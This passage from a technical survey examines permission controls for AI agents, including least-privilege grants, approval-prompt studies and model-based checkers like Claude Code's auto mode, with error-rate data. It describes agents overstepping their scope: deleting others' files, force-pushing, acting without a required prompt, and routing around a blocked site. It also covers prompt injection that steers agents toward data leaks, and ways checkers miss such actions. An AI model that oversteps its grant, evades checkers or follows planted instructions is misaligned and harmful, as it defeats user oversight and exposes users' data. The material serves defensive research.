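An agent that requests more access usually has no credential to offer. It can give a reason, but the model writes that reason, possibly after reading a malicious PDF, and nobody else has signed it. The permission system therefore can't widen a grant based on the agent's reason alone, and a person or a preset policy has to approve the change. The cautious strategy is still useful because the agent and the permission system can establish what is missing before the agent gets any new access.

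A reasonable sequence is to refuse the call, report the missing permission, look for another plan that fits the current grant, and request more access only if there isn't one. AC4A's report of the remaining need shows how this could work. Suppose the user has let the agent read the calendar for January 2026 and asks it to find a free afternoon for a meeting. The agent tries to read everything from 1 January to 15 February. The calendar's developers have chosen to describe needs in whole months, so AC4A calculates:

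```
Need:       read January 2026, read February 2026
Have:       read January 2026
Remaining:  read February 2026
```

AC4A goes through the granted permissions one at a time and subtracts what each one covers from what the call needs. February remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the remainder on the user's dashboard. The agent receives an error that describes the denied access. The agent can then read January alone to look for a free afternoon, and it has a reason to ask for February only if January is full. If the developers had described needs in days, the remainder would have been the first 15 days of February instead of all 28, and the user could have granted less.

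The existing systems contain parts of this sequence but don't always follow its order.

| System | Response to a blocked call | Who can widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Gives the reason and suggests other tools or arguments | A person or an automatic setting |
| Intent certificates | Refuses or asks for clarification | The user, with a new request, up to the fixed policy |
| AC4A | Reports the denied access; a setting determines whether the agent asks or tries something else | The user, or a model in the fully automatic setting |
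| MiniScope | Reports insufficient permission | The user |

MiniScope asks the user for all the access the agent's first plan needs, and the agent looks for another plan only if the user refuses. So the user may have to consider access the task doesn't require. Under AC4A's "Skip" setting, the agent is instructed to suggest a workaround or ask the user how to proceed, which is closer to the sequence above.

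Explaining a refusal can reveal that a confidential file exists, and it tells a manipulated agent which permission to ask for next. Inviting the agent to try other tools can also lead it to a path that the rules don't cover. For example, a browser agent that couldn't go directly to Hacker News reached it through a search engine. The user needs the full explanation to decide, but the agent can often manage with less.

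### Looking for a plan that fits the grant

Zhou and Zhang state the condition for a plan that needs no further access. For a goal *g*, let Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) be the set of plans whose results are at least of quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let *G* be the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

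For the invoice task, suppose *G* lets the agent read this month's invoices and email the total to the accountant. If the agent extracts the figures on the user's laptop, it needs only those two permissions, and the condition holds. If it uploads the PDFs to an online service, the condition fails because the agent also needs permission to disclose them to that service, which *G* doesn't include.

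Minimizing permissions doesn't help if the agent has already chosen a plan that includes an unnecessary upload. A solver like MiniScope's can correctly remove every permission the plan doesn't use, but the user will still get a precise request for access the task never needed.

The quality threshold prevents the opposite mistake of accepting a useless answer because it needs very little access, such as a total guessed from the file names. If the invoices are poor scans that the laptop's software can't read, extracting the figures locally may also fall below *q*. The agent could then reasonably ask to upload the invoices, or offer a total that leaves out the unreadable ones.

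Software can check whether a given plan fits the grant, but it can't easily check that no better plan exists. The agent writes the plans and usually judges their quality, so a careless or manipulated agent can report that only uploading will work. A request for more access would be more convincing if it listed the alternatives the agent tried and explained why they failed.

Agents don't reliably choose the less intrusive option on their own. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. They propose putting a price on access and showing it to the agent while it plans. Permission to read might have a weight of 1, permission to write 3, and permission to change settings or other people's access 9. The price also rises as the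 agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already acquired. Under Meta's Rule of Two, which forbids combining three properties, the multiplier is 1 when the agent has none of them, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. The system refuses the third outright. Giving a permission back doesn't lower the multiplier during the session, because the agent may already have read the data.

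With these prices, an agent could see that uploading the invoices costs more than reading them locally. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they note that a model has no natural reason to save its budget. Developers would have to make low cost part of the agent's objective, and a separate component would have to enforce the limits in case the agent ignored the prices.

Giving each plan a single score can also hide trade-offs between plans. One plan might need access to a private folder on the laptop, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting both plans with their trade-offs when neither is clearly better. Some planners, such as Prudentia, also consider labels on the data.

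### Who writes the rules and what happens when they are wrong

The people and programs that write rules have different information. An app's developers know what a call does, but not why the user wants it. An employer knows which data must never leave the company. Users know what they want, and some systems let them save their own standing rules. A language model can write a rule from the user's request in seconds, but it may misunderstand the request.

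Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 permission systems. Six let users write policies in ordinary language, and five predicted the policy from the request or other context. Twelve enforced policies deterministically, and 11 based them on formal methods. No system fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Most people find it hard to write rules that software can apply exactly, so a model usually translates their instructions into such rules and can introduce errors.

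If a generated rule is too narrow, the agent can't finish its work. Zhu and colleagues found that models often chose insufficient permissions for Outlook, where `Mail.Read` looks like part of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't. The user usually notices this kind of mistake because a call fails. But a user who is tired of failures may approve something much broader than the missing permission to fix the problem.

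A rule that is too broad causes no error message, and the task may still succeed, so nobody has a reason to check the rule until the agent misuses it. Ambiguous requests make such rules more likely, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a manipulated prompt can also lead to a request for a broader grant than the user intended.

As a precaution, the rules can be written before the model reads anything from outside. CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts the limits of a whole coding task before any project text or tool output is available, so instructions planted in the project can't influence the prediction. But the model has to guess which files the task will involve, so a strict prediction will block calls the task needs and a generous one will leave room for misuse.

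Updating the rules during the task avoids some of that guessing but lets outside text influence the updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. Progent detects this by comparing the old and new policies, but that helps only if someone then rejects the looser policy.

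Fixed rules can limit the damage from a bad generated rule. In Progent, an employer can forbid certain calls for every task, and no task rule can override this. But a fixed allow rule also overrides task rules. If the employer always allows `read_file`, a task rule that limits reading to this month's invoices has no effect. Fixed allow rules are therefore best kept for calls that are safe in any task.

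Rules that were correct when written can also become wrong when the app changes. Sharma and Grossman made a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider maintaining these configurations AC4A's most significant practical limitation. A broken configuration can block legitimate work or leave private events visible, and users are likely to complain only about the blocked work. Whoever maintains the rules therefore needs to test calls that should fail as well as calls that should succeed, and to repeat the tests whenever the app changes.

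In AC4A's most permissive setting, which Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO", the agent's permissions expand to fit whatever it tries to do. When AC4A blocks a call, a model works out the missing permission and grants it, and the agent tries again until the call succeeds. The researchers describe this setting as insecure and suitable only for experiments or for cases where a log of the agent's actions is enough.

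## Asking the user to approve an action

When the rules neither allow nor block a call, most permission systems ask the user. Only the user knows what they meant by the request, so they can catch mistakes that no rule describes. But they have to judge the call from a short prompt, usually while doing something else, and they may already have answered dozens like it.

### What a person needs to see

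Suppose the invoice agent wants to email the accountant and attach a file. A prompt that asks only "Allow `send_email`?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. A better one might look like this:

```
Send an email
To:           accounts@example.com (the accountant you named)
Message:      this month's total, $18,240
Attachment:   report.csv, built from 12 full invoices
You asked:    "email the total to my accountant"
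Undo:         not possible after sending
Permission:   this email only
```

The prompt shows the action, the object, the recipient, the amount, whether the user can undo the action, and how long the permission lasts. For other actions, the amount might be a price or a number of files. The software that checks the call should supply these facts, not the agent. By comparing the attachment line with their own request, the user can see that the agent is about to send much more than the total.

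Existing approval prompts often show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. One prompt asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`. The effects of that command, like those of `npm test`, depend on the script it runs.

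Users can miss a command's effect when it is shown outside the approval prompt. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. The harmful command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved, even though the agent's history just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

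The stated duration of a permission can also mislead users. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started without earlier folder permissions, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions. A user who allowed access "for this session" could therefore restore that access weeks later by reopening the conversation.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. In one scenario, similar to the example above, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of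 which broke the user's restrictions.

| Information on the screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

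Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Stating it didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. It also requires software that tracks where each file came from, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people.

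Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds per prompt, the user would need about 13 minutes to review the 24 calls in the earlier invoice example.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a model would replace the user as the default reviewer of most actions in Claude Code. To support the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) described an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

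The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automatic permission checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline would be expected if people stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless. It could also be partly because people who click through quickly see more prompts, and so are more likely to reach 50. Wauters similarly found that players in the game improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats toward the end, although the approaching deadline could also explain the later misses.

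Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if nearly all of the commands are safe, an attentive user would approve about as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans and are willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because people can also reject a plan when they want the work done differently.

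Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let an interpreter such as Python run any code, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

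The experiment has two main limitations. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they might have been less careful than on their own computers. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while it had a decision to justify. It didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't tell whether the few who blocked the dangerous one were attentive or just refused many commands.

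The article is also not entirely clear about who the testers were. It calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Willison, who writes about software security, readily believed the main result because he considers confirmation fatigue real, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

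### Letting users write the rules

If people stop reading repeated prompts, they could instead decide in advance what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting the inbox and getting to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were out of scope, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

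Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

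| Design | Participants | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time, including any setup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model passes on uncertain actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user writes rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection, about 20 percentage points worse than approving every action. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model-assisted design did not. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved was too small and uncertain to count as a benefit.

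Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Of the 245 out-of-scope actions in this group, 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these. Only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

So the rules did little by themselves, but that doesn't explain why participants with rules did worse than those without. When prompted about an out-of-scope action, participants with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who were asked about every action. A selection effect could explain some of this gap, because participants who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. But it can't explain all of it, because even counting the out-of-scope actions that the rules blocked automatically, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group without.

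Yan's data can't show what caused the rest. People who have just written rules may examine each request less closely because they feel they have already set their limits, but this is a guess. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so their sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

The broad categories probably encouraged people to choose "ask". "Spend money" covered both the airport ride that the user needed and the lounge pass that nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. But both actions involving private information were out of scope, and "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't know which requests would come, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. When participants had answered "never"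 to an example before the task and were later prompted about a similar real action, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more participants for the group with rules alone because it was smaller than the others. The result was similar in the original random sample, where the rules blocked 25 points less than per-action approval. But only 16 people in that sample had written rules, so the estimate is imprecise.

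Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as out of scope, but 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it, and many users would welcome the call. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of out-of-scope actions instead of 59.6%. A user who understands an extra action and approves it has widened the agent's authority, as the prompt is meant to allow. The study can't separate these informed approvals from careless ones.

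### Why one group blocked 60% and the other 14%

Yan's participants blocked out-of-scope actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. If anything, one would expect the opposite, because the commands were clearly dangerous, while several of the out-of-scope actions were merely unrequested.

The studies differed in several ways that could explain this. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of scope, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary prompts. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", while the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during coding work. Yan also described each action in plain language, for example "Read your private messages", but Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Neither study varied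 these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Wauters's game suggests that technical commands are not the main reason. Its players also judged commands, under time pressure, and caught about two thirds of the threats. But they knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were bad, even people with the least informative screen blocked 45% of the bad ones.

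People notice far fewer attacks when they aren't looking for them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had set up to act against them. Participants were given no hint that the study was about security, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Noticing an attack isn't the same as refusing a prompt, but the result is much closer to Anthropic's than to Yan's.

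One possible explanation is that people adjust to how rarely they need to say no. Psychologists have studied this in tasks such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making the target rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. People remain about as able to tell a target from a harmless object, but they require more evidence before reporting one. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

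Approving commands may work the same way, but none of the agent studies tested this by varying how often bad requests appeared. Yan's results give the idea little support. Seven of the ten prompts were out of scope in the model-assisted design, compared with seven of 18 when participants were asked to approve every action, yet people blocked slightly less in the model-assisted design. Perhaps rarity matters only when bad requests are very rare, or perhaps the instructions and the interruption of other work matter more.

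### How practitioners read requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, about a third said they check which file the request names, and a fifth said they approve by default. Participants could choose more than one answer.

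These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities. People may well overstate how carefully they read. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stops reading when a deadline is a few hours away and only tests the result.

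About three quarters of the practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98%) are more willing to let an agent read than do other things. This could explain why players of Wauters's game missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that reached outside the project, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the login keys for a cloud account. That command only reads a file, so someone looking for deletions or changes can easily let it through. In the survey, 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, but to apply that rule they have to recognize what the file contains.

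The same habits also cause false blocks. In the game, players refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They evidently reacted to the command's reputation for deleting things. A prompt such as "delete 212 generated files; the next build will recreate them" would let people judge the command by its effect. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend telling users whether and how they can reverse an action.

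A user's refusal can be unclear to the agent. It might mean that the agent should find another way to do the task, or that it shouldn't pursue that result at all. One interviewee refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusal. A prompt could offer both choices, for example "don't upload the invoices to this service" and "don't send the invoices to anyone outside the company". If the user chose the second, the system would have to apply it to every tool.

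### Asking less often and about larger decisions

A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it states a purpose. For the invoice task, the agent could propose to read this month's files, add up the totals on the laptop, and send one email without an attachment. The user would notice an unnecessary upload more easily in such a plan than in the nineteenth of 24 calls. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with plans when asked to approve them. As with generated rules, the user should approve the plan before the agent opens files from outside, and the system should then check each call against the plan.

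Users still need checkpoints after they approve a plan. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. The paper presents a method for choosing when to ask during the task. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants who tried it preferred confirming intermediate steps, since an early error can otherwise spoil everything that follows. In the invoice task, a good time to ask would be after the agent has found the invoices and before it sends anything.

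Related calls can share a prompt if they have the same consequence. For example, one prompt could cover reading all of this month's invoices, with the list available for the user to check. Sending the email has a different consequence, so it needs its own prompt. Yan's category for spending money is an example of a group that is too broad. A system could also learn groups from experience. As Yan proposes, it might suggest a rule for a recipient after the user approves several messages to that recipient. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so the user should have to accept the rule explicitly.

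Most prompts should be about wider access. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets its agents read logs and documentation freely and work within the user's project. Higher-risk changes outside the project need approval. So does every job submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, one of which is dangerous. If the rules can safely settle 190 of them, the user gets ten prompts instead of 200, and one of the ten should be refused. This works only if the rules don't allow the dangerous call, and Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions.

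The remaining prompts should interrupt the user and be easy to verify, as Li, Dai and colleagues recommend for warnings. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. A system could also occasionally show a harmless test prompt that the user ought to refuse, and tell them if they approve it. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short periods with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare targets later. This method might not work as well for permission prompts, and it would add to the interruptions that caused the problem.

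After the user answers, the system should show what it now allows the agent to do. Over half of the surveyed practitioners wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and about as many wanted finer control over its permissions. A page of active grants could list each grant's folder, recipient and expiry, and the approval that created it, with a button to withdraw the grant.

A permission settings page has to state when the agent will act without asking. The Claude chatbot has a "Needs approval" setting, but Michael and Roesner observed it creating an email draft under that setting without a prompt. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is fairly harmless, and the inference may have been correct. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require a prompt every time.

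## Using a model to approve or block actions

A permission checker is a model, separate from the agent, that approves or blocks the agent's tool calls. Unlike a fixed rule, it can read the user's request and judge whether an unusual command fits. It also doesn't tire after 50 prompts, as a person might. But it can misread the request, and a user who has stopped watching may not notice. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published that day, describes it as an alternative to the setting that skips all permission prompts.

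### What Claude Code's checker reviews

The checker reviews only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules for allowing, blocking or asking. It then lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files. Most other actions, including shell commands and internet requests, go to the checker. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as permission to run anything in Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

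Suppose a user asks Claude Code to total the invoices in a project folder. The agent can read the invoices and write the total to a file there without review. If text in a supplier's PDF then leads it to try to upload the invoices to a website, the checker reviews the upload command.

The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls, so it never sees the PDF. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the design leaves these out because tool results can contain planted instructions and the agent's explanations might lead the checker to a bad decision. The checker should still block the upload, because the user never asked for it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted text made the checker worse at catching actions that went too far. A checker that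 read only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked others that users had plainly requested.

The drawback of this design is that the checker can't always determine what a command refers to. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent found that identifier in a search for the user's jobs or made it up.

The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags a call, the same model rereads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

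The instructions tell the checker to judge a command by what it would do, and to treat anything the agent chose as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch. Users can also set limits in conversation. Anthropic says that if a user writes "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But the checker finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software summarizes older messages. To approve a force-push, the user has to name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough.

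When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to the ordinary permission prompts. If the checker gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the call.

Automated runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, which Anthropic described as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent continues. Continuing suits a long overnight job, but it also gives a misled agent more chances to find wording that the checker accepts.

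### How often it is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 overeager actions from sessions in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions allowed (52) | Data leaks allowed (1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
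| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

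By August, Anthropic had evidence that few people review that carefully. In the experiment where testers approved most of the dangerous commands, the checker blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped six that it allowed. The checker's performance didn't decline over long sessions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

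This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is among all sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode will look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

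Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, found further weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the checker more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the checker's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

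Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection for Anthropic. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the same models with permission checks turned off, so this result is weak evidence of how well the checker works.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can reach, and it needs approval to go beyond those limits. Approval requests go to the user by default, but the user can turn on a setting called Auto-review that sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent.

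OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer should block, among other things, attempts to send secrets to untrusted destinations, searches for login details, and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. Its full policy is public, and companies and individual users can change it. Requests to let Codex operate other apps on the computer still go to the user.

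Unlike Claude Code's checker, this one can read part of the agent's tool output and run its own read-only searches. This lets it find out who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it, but also means that instructions planted in a tool result can reach it.

According to OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. This high approval rate, like that of Claude Code users, doesn't by itself show how careful the reviewer is. When the reviewer refuses a request, it explains why, and OpenAI found that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases. Repeated refusals end the run, partly to stop the agent from trying to game the reviewer.

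In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. This suggests that Auto-review helps considerably, but full-access mode also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

### Ordinary commands with the wrong target

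The commands in Anthropic's August experiment were clearly dangerous. An agent can also do damage with a command that looks routine, when the job it cancels or the file it deletes belongs to someone else. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests for this.

AmPermBench has 128 tasks of four kinds: canceling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting code branches. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many objects they might cover and how much harm a mistake would do. One request names a single job, while another asks the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. For each task, a fixed reference answer lists the objects the agent may change.

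The researchers ran the tasks in Claude Code's auto mode and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). Edits to files in the project folder made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, and auto mode's checker did not review them. Among the actions it did review, the checker allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

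File edits mattered most when the agent was deleting stored files. The usual command was sometimes unavailable, so the agent instead removed entries from `objects.json`, which represents the contents of a cloud storage service in the benchmark. In most real projects, editing a file like this wouldn't delete anything from the cloud, so the 81.0% probably overstates what people would encounter. The gap does exist in projects that keep live operational settings in the same folder as their code.

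Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. They also used a model to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

### Stating the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains many of these misses with a later experiment. The experiment ran the same 128 tasks in November with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Software labeled each action by comparing its targets with the reference answers.

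The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorized actions, so permissiveness alone doesn't explain their errors. Codex's checker blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. None of the three distinguished authorized actions from out-of-scope ones to a statistically significant degree.

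Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. In a common test of nine models, showing the checker what the tools had returned didn't reduce the overall miss rate either.

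Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Even if a checker had ownership information, it could still lack evidence that the user wanted to keep a colleague's files.

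To test whether the missing rules were the cause, the researchers added a sentence to each request. In the request about experiment files, the added sentence limited deletion to files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to a component called auth. It gave these conditions but didn't list the files. The researchers then had each product's checker judge the recorded actions again, without running them.

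Checkers don't always give the same answer for the same action. On three passes over the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16. The researchers therefore also repeated the decisions on the original requests and used the repeated decisions as the baseline instead of the first run.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: first run | Repeated on original requests | With added limits | Authorized actions blocked: repeated on original requests | With added limits |
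|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

False approvals and false blocks both fell in all three products, though the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. Making a checker stricter usually reduces false approvals but increases false blocks, so a drop in both suggests that the checkers had lacked information.

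Tool results became useful once the limits were explicit. In the common test, adding them reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for commands that cancel a job by its identifier. Checkers given the limits but no tool results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because the identifier didn't show who owned the job. With the results, they missed 4%. Hiding tool results from Claude Code's checker protects it from planted instructions but also removes the evidence it needs to apply a rule about ownership.

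Codex's remaining errors came instead from approving actions that its reviewer had correctly rated as low in authorization. The reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A rule blocking every action with a low authorization rating would have stopped those 16.

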